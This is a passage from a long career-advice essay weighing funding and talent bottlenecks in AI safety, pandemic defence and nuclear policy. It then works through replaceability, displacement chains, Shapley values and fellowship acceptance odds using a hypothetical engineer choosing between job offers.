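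Share prices can fall just as fast. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and had fallen by more than a fifth two trading days later. Shares elsewhere in the industry had already dropped. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026 that an index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

Suppose the founders honour their pledge and 5% of it goes to AI safety, spread evenly over ten years. At $87.64 a share, that is about $590 million a year, which could roughly double the field's funding. If each grantmaker still handled $10 million a year, the field would need 59 more grantmakers, about as many as Hazell's highest estimate of the current number. If the shares lost half their value, it would need about 30 new ones. Foundations could manage with fewer by making larger grants to organisations they already know, but those organisations would then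 need more staff, and METR already can't hire enough people to use the money it could raise.

Stan also points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on what investors think those companies are worth. A fall in AI share prices would reduce the funding for scrutiny. It might also slow AI development, which would remove some of the need for scrutiny. But existing models would remain in use, and a nonprofit that had relied on pledged shares to hire staff might have to lay off people it had taken years to find.

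An evaluator may also refuse this money. METR accepts free computing from the leading AI companies but refuses donations from them and their employees, according to 金融界. Under that rule, it could not accept a grant from Anthropic's fund or a gift from an Anthropic employee. Other evaluators may have different rules. The engineer should ask the one that made the offer how many months of salaries it already has in the bank, and whether the rest of its funding depends on shares that nobody has sold yet.

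## What do biosecurity and nuclear risk reduction lack most?

In work on engineered pandemics, the main gaps seem to be in designing and manufacturing physical equipment such as masks. In work on nuclear war, private funders receive many more promising proposals than they can afford, and the governments with the largest arsenals are not negotiating limits on them. AI safety organisations, by contrast, mostly complain that they can't find experienced people.

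A skill that is common in one area can be scarce in another. For example, AI safety has few obvious uses for the experience of a mechanical engineer who has spent ten years taking moulded plastic products from first design to mass production, but biosecurity may need it badly.

### Defences against an engineered pandemic

Much of the recent evidence about worst-case pandemics comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. His first aim is prevention, but if that fails, he wants protective equipment, clean buildings and early detection to buy time for vaccines and drugs.

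Prevention includes screening DNA orders, which means that companies making DNA compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses. An attacker with good instructions from an AI model would still need the material. Defending against an attack can cost far more than preparing one. A researcher made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, while the US spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine. Snyder-Beattie was already spending most of his budget on prevention, including work on how to write screening into regulation. Careful screening by one company achieves little if an attacker can order from another, so screening now seems to need a legal requirement more than it needs money. Lawyers and legislative staff could help create one, as could officials who know some biology. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology warns that officials can't design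 biotechnology policy without a general understanding of the science.

Early detection matters because a virus can spread unnoticed for a long time, as HIV did for over 50 years. The Centre for Future Generations' *Reinforcing biosecurity* recommends continuous metagenomic sequencing, in which a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, instead of testing for one known virus. Snyder-Beattie said that 10 to 12 people were working on the detection system he described, and that it needed more people with experience in bioinformatics, laboratory work, logistics or government affairs. That mix suggests the difficulty is running such a system on a large scale, though he didn't say which skills were hardest to find.

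For protective equipment, Snyder-Beattie favours elastomeric respirators, reusable rubbery masks. By his account, one lets through about 1% of particles, works for six months without a new filter and keeps for 20 years in storage. A model without an exhaust valve also filters the wearer's breath, so if an infected person and a bystander both wear one, only about one particle in 10,000 passes between them. He thought $50 million could cover everyone in Norway, at about $9 a person.

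The open questions about these masks mostly concern engineering and manufacturing: which design to use, how cheaply it can be made, and how to deliver millions of masks in an emergency. The project had about three full-time staff and an interim chief executive. Snyder-Beattie wanted a permanent chief executive and people who knew manufacturing, product design or communications. But the masks also need a buyer. During COVID the US national stockpile had too few masks for essential workers. The Frontier's *Pox Populi with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Charlie Petty, and Josh Wentzel* discusses why investors hold back from biodefence and whether individual US states could build stockpiles. If no government will pay for a stockpile, the field lacks officials who can get one into a budget more than it lacks designers.

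People take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need buildings with clean air. Propylene glycol, a chemical in theatrical fog, damages germs. Snyder-Beattie thought the US had enough of it to treat all its industrial floor space and many homes, but nobody was working full-time on how to distribute it. Nobody was working full-time on improvised air filters either, and these still needed testing.

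Far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, may be further along. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Panel Bios*, the first direct demonstration that it can dramatically reduce transmission between people came in 2026. The source is a university describing its own researcher's field, and it gives no figures. If the result holds up, the main bottleneck for far-UVC should shift from science towards making lamps cheaply and persuading building owners to install them.

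Both science and manufacturing limit vaccines and drugs. The international goal is to have a vaccine within 100 days of detecting a new virus. Snyder-Beattie wanted more researchers to work out a strategy for the worst cases, and agreed that they would benefit from biomedical training. On manufacturing, the trade publication BioPharm International (2026) reports an industry survey in which 36% of respondents couldn't hire process development staff and 27% had too few process engineers. But this industry also makes ordinary medicines, so a new engineer at a cancer drug factory strengthens pandemic defences only if the factory could switch to vaccines in an emergency.

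### How much weight can one funder's list bear?

Snyder-Beattie was recruiting when he gave the interview, so he had a reason to make the shortages sound severe. The interviewer wasn't entirely neutral either, because someone on the mask project sits on the board of 80,000 Hours, as the organisation disclosed. But the field is small, so many people could have contradicted him if somebody had been working full-time on glycol. He also controls a large budget, so he could pay for some of these jobs.

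The interview's age is a bigger problem. One good hiring round in the sixteen months since could have filled most of the gaps he named. He was also still deciding at the time whether to put a lot of money into masks.

Almost four years before the interview, Will Bradshaw made a similar complaint in *Biosecurity needs engineers and materials scientists* (2021). He argued that people from biology, medicine and public policy dominated the biosecurity work close to effective altruism, while work on protective equipment and pandemic-safe buildings badly needed engineers. This too is one person's opinion, and it is now five years old, but two similar complaints so far apart suggest that the field has been slow to attract engineers.

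Bradshaw meant engineers who build physical things, not software engineers. Snyder-Beattie was more encouraging to outsiders. Half of his team had no background in biology, and he counted a former Amazon software engineer among the people with the highest impact in the field.

### The MacArthur withdrawal as a test

Nuclear policy is a rare case where we can see what happens when a field loses one of its largest funders. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which the MacArthur Foundation gave about $15 million. In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after giving a final $30 million over three years. Toma, who had worked for a network of peace and security funders, predicted with "very high confidence" that many experts would leave too, perhaps for good.

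If money was the bottleneck, good work should have stopped for lack of funding, and funders should quickly have found good projects for any new money.

The second prediction has held up well. In 2025 several funders formed the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications and led to 12 grants worth $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at more than $68 million, which exceeds Toma's figure for a whole year of private funding. The consortium therefore funded about 8% of what it considered promising. Longview uses the same page to seek donations, so it has an interest in stressing how much good work it can't afford. But even if only a quarter of the $68 million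 was for proposals that deserved support, that would be $17 million, about three times what the consortium gave.

The first prediction is much harder to check. Figures in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, show private funding falling from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, when MacArthur was still making grants. Large multi-year grants may distort these totals, but MacArthur's exit clearly wasn't the only change. The replacement money also didn't arrive as planned. Longview had expected to give about $10 million a year, but that depended on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in late 2022. Nobody seems to have published a count of the experts who left, so the brain drain is still unconfirmed.

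MacArthur's reason for leaving points to a different bottleneck. It spent $100 million on the programme between 2015 and 2020. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, outside evaluators found in 2020 that grantees had helped produce credible policy proposals, keep governments talking and slightly reduce the production and storage of nuclear material. But the evaluators saw no path from this work to a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The Arms Control Association, which MacArthur funded, reports in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that the board gave much the same reason for leaving.

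More money would probably pay for more good research and more meetings between rival countries' experts. Whether these would lower the risk of nuclear war depends largely on what governments do with them.

### Is there a shortage of younger nuclear experts?

Nuclear policy seems to be short of money for training, and perhaps of jobs afterwards, more than of interested young people. IGCC, a University of California institute, had nearly 150 applicants for the 32 places on its summer course in nuclear policy, and about a dozen of those places went to staff of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory (IGCC 2026). The federal government froze a grant intended for the course, which went ahead only because Longview paid for it.

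Experienced people are harder to find, at least in government. In *Securing the Future*, McAllister (2026) studied the American nuclear security workforce through 17 interviews and a discussion with 12 specialists. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, employs about 62,000 people, including contractors at its laboratories and plants. About 18% could retire now, and more than half have under five years' experience at their site. McAllister cites a 2022 study that found relatively few mid-career staff in many parts of the wider nuclear workforce. NNSA requested funding for 2,003 federal staff in 2026, 15% fewer than the 2,369 it estimated in 2020 that it would need.

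But this shortage is of people to protect weapons, materials and reactors. Demand for them is growing because the US is modernising its weapons and wants more nuclear power. Their work may prevent theft or sabotage, but it doesn't include negotiating limits on arsenals, so a shortage of nuclear workers doesn't mean that arms control groups have jobs to fill. NNSA also paid for McAllister's study.

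### Can more staff help if leaders won't negotiate?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its main limits for another year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently didn't reply to Russia before the treaty expired. He said he wanted a new, modernised treaty instead.

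Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, along with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

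If a treaty requires both willing leaders and skilled negotiators, and the leaders are unwilling, another negotiator adds nothing today, just as the junior researcher added nothing to a programme without a free mentor. But expertise can last for years, unlike a mentor's spare hour. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, quotes a Russian spokesman who said that replacing New START would take "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations". He was partly complaining about American delay, but if he is right about the work involved, a lack of experts would start to matter as soon as leaders became willing. Governments may also be losing experts. The Federation of American Scientists points to funding cuts at the US State Department.

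Longview makes grants on this reasoning. It pays for research that can wait "on the shelf for when political windows open", for unofficial talks between rival powers, and for preparing technically trained people to work in government.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each year that serious treaty talks begin, or 41% over five years. If ten well-prepared experts would raise the chance that those talks produce a successful treaty from 30% to 35%, together they add about two percentage points to the overall chance of a treaty, or 0.2 points each. Such a gain could justify ten careers if the treaty would make nuclear war much less likely.

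The increase from 30% to 35% is the weak point, because MacArthur's evaluators found that its grantees had already added to a stock of credible proposals. Another paper on limits for American and Russian warheads might therefore make almost no difference, while an answer to a newer problem might make a large one. Some of the consortium's grants address newer problems. It gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $600,000 to study how to verify compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and gave another group $473,500 to estimate the size of China's nuclear programme from open sources.

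Governments can do some useful work on their own, without waiting for a rival to agree to a treaty. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, encourages nuclear-armed countries to review their own systems for faults that could lead to an accidental or unauthorised launch. The US has already done such a review.

Conflict between great powers could also start over something other than nuclear weapons. The consortium's grants include work on crisis communication channels, confidence-building measures between the US and China, and how Russia might exploit a crisis in which the US faces two opponents at once. In Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, called for people with deep knowledge of technology, politics and the regions involved. He is one funder and named no vacancies,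 but his description suggests that someone who can read Chinese military writing, and whom Chinese experts will agree to meet, would be harder to replace than a general analyst.

A few people can change political will. For example, an aide whom an influential senator trusts might persuade the senator to demand talks. That requires political capital, which a newcomer can't get from a two-week course.

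### Where would a mechanical engineer be scarce?

The engineer who has spent ten years on moulded plastics has several options.

| Area | Possible work | Evidence of scarcity | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic equipment | Design a cheap mask and plan how to make millions of them | In 2025 Snyder-Beattie asked for people with manufacturing and product design experience | This is one funder's view from 16 months ago, and there may be only a few jobs |
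| Vaccine and drug plants | Expand and run production lines | 27% of respondents to an industry survey had too few process engineers | Employers may want experience with biological products, and much of the output has little to do with pandemics |
| Nuclear policy | Study how inspectors could verify an agreement | The consortium funded MIT's verification study, and IGCC gives about half its places to people with technical training | Few groups have money for such a job, and it may require physics |
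| Nuclear security | Improve the physical protection of weapons and reactors | NNSA has fewer staff than it estimated it would need | McAllister's sources stress cybersecurity, sensors and networks more than mechanical design |
| AI safety | Manage projects or operations | Employers report a shortage of experienced operations staff and project managers | The engineer's experience of managing people would count, but not their knowledge of manufacturing |

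The mask project has the strongest case. It is the only option in the table for which a funder has asked for almost exactly this person. A fourth full-time employee would also have made the team a third larger, while one more person at NNSA and its sites would increase a workforce of 62,000 by less than 0.002%. These percentages don't measure the good done, since a small team's project can still fail. A low headcount alone also doesn't show that important work is being left undone, but Snyder-Beattie named specific tasks that nobody was doing.

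The engineer's degree wouldn't rule out the other areas. The board member on the mask project studied mechanical engineering, then worked in AI safety and briefly ran METR. Her ability to run an organisation probably helped her more there than her engineering knowledge did.

The order can reverse for somebody else. Suppose a graduate in international relations speaks Mandarin and has written a thesis on China's nuclear forces. Nuclear policy suits this background, but the graduate would compete there for very little money with many people who have similar training. The AI safety leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 said they had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and people with policy experience. A few months learning about AI might give this graduate a much rarer combination of skills than another degree in nuclear policy would. Similarly, virologists often apply for biosecurity jobs,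 but a virologist might be the only one at an organisation that tests whether AI models could help someone make a virus.

Before leaving a job, the mechanical engineer should find out what has happened to the mask project since August 2025, especially whether Coefficient Giving decided to pay for production, whether the team has settled on a design, and who is now in charge of getting it made.

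## What would happen if someone else took the job?

If nobody else available knew how to get a mask into mass production, the mechanical engineer's refusal would leave that work undone. The software engineer's refusal may matter less. If the evaluator that made the offer also has a strong second candidate who would accept tomorrow, much of the work would get done either way. The software engineer's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they take the role and what happens if they don't. It depends partly on replaceability, which is how close the next person in line would come to achieving the same.

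### The surgeon and the charity doctor

Effective altruists have often explained replaceability with the example of a surgeon. In *Replaceability*, the blogger jefftk (2012) imagines one who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, for a total of about 4,000. If she retires at 47, about 2,000 of those operations are still to come, but other surgeons save those patients. Her colleagues work longer hours until the hospital hires a replacement.

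Benjamin Todd's 80,000 Hours article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* describes a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Someone else would probably have taken her post, so her true impact is fewer than 100 lives saved. In his 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd suggested dividing the true impact by the apparent impact. If her career saves ten lives that would otherwise have been lost, the ratio is 10%. One reason to expect a low ratio is that Britain's 100,000 or so doctors already treat the most urgent cases, so an extra doctor adds less.

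The philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) applies the idea to charity work. In its example, a graduate named Sophie can work as a charity doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in another job and donate two-thirds. As a doctor, she would save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, and the next applicant might save nine, so Sophie would save only one more life a week than they would. Someone would also replace her in the lucrative job, but would probably donate very little. Replaceability therefore counts in favour of earning to give.

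MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. The donations would pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the graduate's. Half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway, so the multiple is 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40. In Sophie's case nine-tenths would have happened anyway, which would raise the multiple to 200. The calculation assumes that more money leads to more workers, and METR's experience suggests that sometimes it doesn't.

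### Following the displaced person

The comparison between ten lives and nine leaves out the patients the other doctor would presumably treat elsewhere if Sophie got the job. MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than his example. Todd's master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), had already made the correction. It calls a comparison that stops at the first replacement "Simple Analysis". Each displaced person displaces someone else, so the thesis proposes adding up the effects of every step in the chain.

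As an invented example, suppose the software engineer would produce 500 points of value a year at the evaluator and the runner-up would produce 400. The naive gain from the engineer taking the job is 100 points. If the runner-up would then add 250 points elsewhere, that is also a gain, but the 200 points the engineer would have added elsewhere are lost.

net gain = (500 − 400) + 250 − 200 = 150

You can check this by comparing the two arrangements. With the engineer at the evaluator, the two people add 500 + 250 = 750 points. With the runner-up there, they add 400 + 200 = 600. If the evaluator would otherwise have left the post empty, only the engineer's work changes, so the gain is 500 − 200 = 300.

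The runner-up's 250 points come from a chain of job changes. She might produce 350 at a second organisation, where a third person would have produced 300. That third person might then produce 200 in a university post that would otherwise have stayed empty. The chain adds 350 − 300 + 200 = 250. If the third person instead left for an ordinary job, the chain would add only 50, and the engineer's net gain would be 100 + 50 − 200 = −50. The engineer's own 200 needs to be calculated the same way, because another job may also have a runner-up.

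If everyone in the chain did each job equally well, the swaps would cancel out and only the end of the chain would matter, where somebody either fills an empty post or leaves the field. The engineer could then take a famous job and have the impact of filling an obscure one. Nobody can trace a real chain for more than a step or two, but it is often possible to guess whether there are too few jobs for people with a particular skill or too few people for the jobs.

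### Why did 80,000 Hours retreat?

By 2015 Todd thought that people were misusing the argument. Some concluded that they would achieve little at a good nonprofit because someone else would do the work, and others used it to excuse harmful jobs. He wrote for 80,000 Hours that an employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and a displaced candidate may do good elsewhere. Even if a surgeon who appears to save 100 people has only half that impact, she still saves 50. Todd apologised for sometimes oversimplifying the idea and worried that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own.

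In the 2020 interview he guessed that replaceability might cut a person's impact by about half. Other uncertainties are much larger, so he advised people to concentrate on how much good the organisation does, on personal fit, and on career capital, which is the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that help a person do more later.

This is sensible advice for telling a very valuable role from a nearly useless one. It works less well for choosing between two good roles, because that choice depends on the value left after subtracting the alternative. The engineer's work at the evaluator was worth 500 points in every version of the sum above, but the net gain ranged from 300 to −50, so a correction that is modest relative to the role's value can reverse the decision.

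### Does one more worker mean one more job?

An economist's answer, in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, is that a person who joins a field usually adds somewhere between zero jobs and one. In the textbook model, an extra willing worker pushes pay down very slightly. Employers respond by creating posts, and some other workers respond by leaving. Together, the new posts and the departures make room for the newcomer:

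extra jobs = D ÷ (D + S)

The elasticity of demand, *D*, measures how strongly hiring responds to pay, and the elasticity of supply, *S*, measures how strongly the number of willing workers responds to it. If *D* is 3 and *S* is 1, the newcomer adds three-quarters of a job and displaces a quarter of a worker. A single applicant's effect on pay would be too small to notice, but if 1,000 extra applicants would lead employers to create 750 jobs, each applicant adds 0.75 of a job on average.

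The article puts the number close to zero for British barristers, because the profession limits places. It suggests less than half a job in banking and consulting, where people can easily move to another industry, and between half and one in charities, whose staff particularly want to work there. These are informed guesses, since few studies measure both elasticities for a single industry.

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn objects that some employers don't hire for a fixed number of posts. He says the trading firm Jane Street hires everyone it finds who is good enough, which he calls threshold hiring. A recruit to a firm like that takes nobody's place, so the firm has one more worker.

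Paul Christiano replied to Kuhn by asking how the threshold was set. He argued that as more people enter finance, an extra trader makes less money for any firm, so firms should slowly raise their standards, and a later applicant fails to meet them. This looks like threshold hiring from the inside, but much more like supply and demand across the whole industry. In the same discussion, Todd estimated that one more worker adds 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

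Christiano is probably right about large, settled industries. But Todd later pointed out that a startup with 50 staff and room for 1,000 may take many years to reach the point where one hire crowds out another, and most people will have changed jobs by then. METR seems to fit this description. If the evaluator does too, it would hire both finalists, and the engineer's gain would be 300 points, the same as if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. Hiring both works only if somebody has time to supervise them. The engineer can ask whether the evaluator would take two people.

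### When the other candidate shares your values, and when not

Applicants for jobs in existential-risk work often have similar goals. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a software developer who takes a job at Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone weaker, and that person goes to Charity C. All three charities end up with a slightly better developer, even if the first two candidates were almost equally good.

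If someone else would have done a research assistant's work equally well, the assistant's counterfactual impact depends on what that other person does instead. If that person goes on to help a different good researcher, the field has gained an assistant. A commenter on the essay argued that the assistant has no counterfactual impact in this situation, which is right if the other person finds nothing useful to do.

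Colleagues with the same values can also make different contributions. The essay suggests that a civil servant on a pandemic team might be the only one who thinks to include laboratory leaks in the strategy. Small differences in skill can matter too. One fundraiser may persuade a donor to give $1 million where a slightly worse one would have got nothing. Sometimes there is no other candidate, such as when an emergency requires somebody who already has a security clearance. The essay also mentions unpleasant jobs that nobody stays in for long, but warns that they can damage people's health and advises anyone considering one to talk to friends and family first.

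The calculation changes if the runner-up doesn't care about existential risk, because displacing them from an ordinary job doesn't free them to work on reducing it. Most of the engineer's impact then comes from choices the runner-up would not have made. Todd's example is a journalist who uses what freedom the job allows to write about neglected problems.

The case is harder when the other candidate is just as altruistic but has different priorities. Suppose the runner-up would otherwise work on farm animal welfare and add what she would call 250 points. If the engineer thinks existential risk matters ten times as much, they would count this as 25, and the net gain would fall from 150 to 100 + 25 − 200 = −75. People further down the chain are even less likely to share the engineer's priorities, because the engineer's decision doesn't select for people who do.

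Different priorities can also make someone harder to replace. Two finalists for a grantmaking job may be equally able, but one expects dangerous AI within three years and the other within thirty. They would fund different projects, so each may think it matters a lot who gets the job, while their employer sees little difference between them. Each should give that belief less weight, because they can't both be right and the other finalist has probably thought about it too. In theory, someone could even apply to an organisation whose cause they consider unimportant so that the runner-up might move to a better one, but they could hardly do this without misleading the employer.

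### What a bottleneck does to the sum

When a skill is scarce, the next candidate is likely to be much worse, or there may be none. If the next candidate is good, other employers are probably eager to hire her. Each of these possibilities raises the engineer's net gain. When a skill is plentiful, the next candidate is nearly as good and may have nowhere else useful to work, so the net gain is smaller. The points in this table are again invented.

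| Situation | Engineer in the role | Runner-up in the role | Runner-up adds elsewhere | Engineer's alternative | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce skill, post would stay empty | 500 | – | – | 200 | 300 |
| Scarce skill, weak runner-up | 500 | 250 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| The original example | 500 | 400 | 250 | 200 | 150 |
| Famous vacancy, many strong finalists, few other openings | 800 | 780 | 50 | 200 | −130 |

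The famous vacancy has the most valuable work in the table, but it is the only one the engineer should turn down. The employer would still prefer the engineer, because it would get 20 more points. But it doesn't lose the 200 points the engineer would have added elsewhere, and it gains nothing from whatever the runner-up does next.

Todd argued in 2020 that you do some good whether or not you are replaceable. If you are, you free someone else for other work, and if you aren't, the work depends on you. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, pointed out that if the world has only a hundred good posts and you take the hundredth, the person you displace has nowhere to go. Todd agreed that this makes you more replaceable, but noted that the other person could still earn to give.

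In AI safety, what happens to the runner-up seems to depend on how senior the job is. Someone who narrowly misses a research lead's post can probably find another employer who needs a research lead. But a junior candidate who narrowly beats another may only change which of them waits for a first job.

The estimate of 300 points for an empty post is probably too high, because an employer that fails to hire can spend the salary on something else and the manager gets some time back. If the salary and time are worth 80 points, the gain is 220. The gain is smaller still if the evaluator would have found someone as good as the original runner-up after six months. The engineer's first-year gain is then halfway between 220 and 150, or 185.

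### How far ahead is the best of a hundred?

The best applicant for a job may be hard to replace even when many people apply. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes a simulation of hiring rounds of different sizes. If ability follows a bell curve, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply, and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. But in some jobs a few people may produce many times as much as the rest, as with citations of academic papers. The simulation models this with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. The gap between the top two then grows with the number of applicants, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional.

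Whether this makes the winner less replaceable depends on whether you measure the gap or the ratio between the top two applicants' output. Suppose the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1. Among ten applicants, the best typically produces about 4.7 times as much as a middling applicant, and the second 2.7 times. Among 100, the figures are about 12.3 and 8.6. The gap grows from 2.0 to 3.7 times a middling applicant's output, so the employer loses more by missing out on the best applicant. But the runner-up can now do 70% of what the winner can, up from 58%. The engineer's calculation uses the gap, so on these assumptions a job with many applicants would be a good one to get.

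The simulation's assumptions may well be wrong. 80,000 Hours was very unsure how output is distributed, and cited some evidence that it follows a bell curve even in complex jobs such as medicine. People who would be terrible at a job rarely apply for it, and overqualified people apply for more senior jobs, so real applicants may differ less than the simulated ones. Employers also misjudge applicants. If abilities and errors both follow bell curves and half the variation in interview scores is luck, the gap in ability between two finalists is on average half the gap in their scores.

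The number of people the employer is hiring also matters. If an organisation fills ten posts at once, the relevant comparison is between you and the eleventh-best applicant, who would get a post if you didn't. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Somebody who barely gets into a large fellowship is therefore easy to replace, though the best person in it may not be.

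### Who gets the credit when everyone is needed?

So far each job has been valued on its own, but the evaluator's virus test might need both the engineer, to build the software, and a virologist, to write the questions. Suppose the test is worth 100 points and neither of them could produce anything useful alone. If either left, the world would lose all 100 points, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100. Adding the two impacts makes it look as if they did 200 points of good, though the test is worth only 100.

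Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a different measure, the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they add when they join the team, taken over every order in which the members could join. In this case, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 100, so each person's average is 50.

The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose the engineer could build a cruder test alone, worth 40 points, while the virologist still couldn't produce anything alone.

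| Order of arrival | Engineer adds | Virologist adds |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer first | 40 | 60 |
| Virologist first | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 70 | 30 |

Shapley values always add up to the total impact, so they neither count the same impact twice nor leave it uncredited. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have been enough, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. Shapley values give each of them half the total.

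Sempere also applies the Shapley value to hiring. In the example, one organisation has a post worth 100 points, and several equally good applicants have nothing else to do, so no single applicant has any counterfactual impact. With three applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.3. With *n* applicants, the organisation gets *n*/(*n* + 1) of the total. (Sempere's figures for seven applicants, 85.7 and 2.4, are correct for six.) So when applicants are plentiful, most of the credit belongs to whoever created the post, which fits the idea that posts are then the bottleneck.

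Sempere wants people to use Shapley values for decisions as well as for credit. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 points, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both are giving to the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 and will not want to switch, although separate projects would produce 20 in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximised Shapley values would fund the separate projects. Counterfactual reasoning can also lead to that result, because a donor who expects the other to fund a separate project will do the same. It fails only if they begin with the joint project and neither can count on the other to leave.

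Shapley values can also lead a donor to choose the worse project. Suppose the first donor has already paid $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. The second donor can complete it and produce 15 points, or fund a separate project and produce 10. The second donor's Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5, half of the 15 points, so comparing it with 10 would favor the separate project. Toby Ord, quoted in the discussion of *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, suggests using Shapley values only while the other people's decisions are still "live".

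That essay defends Shapley values with the example of COVID vaccines. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. If two teams are already trying, the third raises the chance of getting at least one vaccine by only 12.5 percentage points, because its work makes a difference only if both others fail. If each team assumes that the other two will try, all three might give up, although together they have an 87.5% chance. The Shapley value gives each team credit for a third of that 87.5%, or about 29 percentage points.

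A critic replied that the 12.5% is correct only if the others go ahead, and that teams with the same goal should talk to each other. In the critic's example, a vaccine is worth 8 points and each attempt costs 2. One or two attempts would produce an expected net gain of 2 points, and three would produce 1. Teams guided by Shapley values would still make all three attempts, because each team would be credited with a third of the expected benefit, about 2.3 points, which is more than an attempt costs. The essay's author answered that different groups can't always coordinate, and that large funders can't treat other funders' decisions as fixed, because those funders react to theirs.

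Someone with a job offer can usually follow the critic's advice, because only a few people's plans matter and most of those people can be contacted. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that whole communities do something similar by listing the best opportunities, working out who should ideally take each one, and then moving towards that arrangement. This can mean giving up a job you would do best. Suppose the engineer would produce 500 points at the evaluator and 200 elsewhere, while the runner-up would produce 450 at the evaluator and 100 elsewhere. The runner-up should have the job, because 450 + 200 is more than 500 + 100.

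80,000 Hours adds that when people's decisions are closely tied, we should assess them as a single agent. The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks that doing good often requires deliberate coordination, but that we can explain this without treating groups as agents. The engineer doesn't need to settle whether groups are agents. If the virologist has already signed a contract and the evaluator can't find another engineer, all 100 points depend on the engineer's answer, even though a fair share of the credit would be 70. If neither has signed, they should compare what they could do together with what each could do elsewhere before either accepts.

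## How likely are you to help, and will the shortage last?

The figure of 500 points a year for the software engineer's output at the evaluator was a guess, and the decision is very sensitive to it. With a runner-up who would produce 400, the net gain came to 150. That gain would rise to 250 if the engineer produced 20% more than expected, and fall to 50 if the engineer produced 20% less. Personal fit therefore matters a lot even when two candidates are close. It also affects whether a candidate gets an offer at all.

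### The odds of getting into a fellowship

The engineer already has an offer, but most newcomers to AI safety research try to get in through a fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, although it expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026. Many also take fewer people than they have room for. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring routes, cites higher acceptance rates, an estimated 3–10% for selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones. Anthropic's fellowship accepts around 1.6%.

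Someone who sends ten applications, each with an independent 3% chance of success, has a 26% chance of getting at least one offer (1 − 0.97^10).

The outcomes of fellowship applications, like those of job applications, aren't really independent. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant's account of one season, recommends putting real effort into the general application for MATS, because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse most of their answers. This saves time, but one weak answer may lead several programmes to reject the same applicant.

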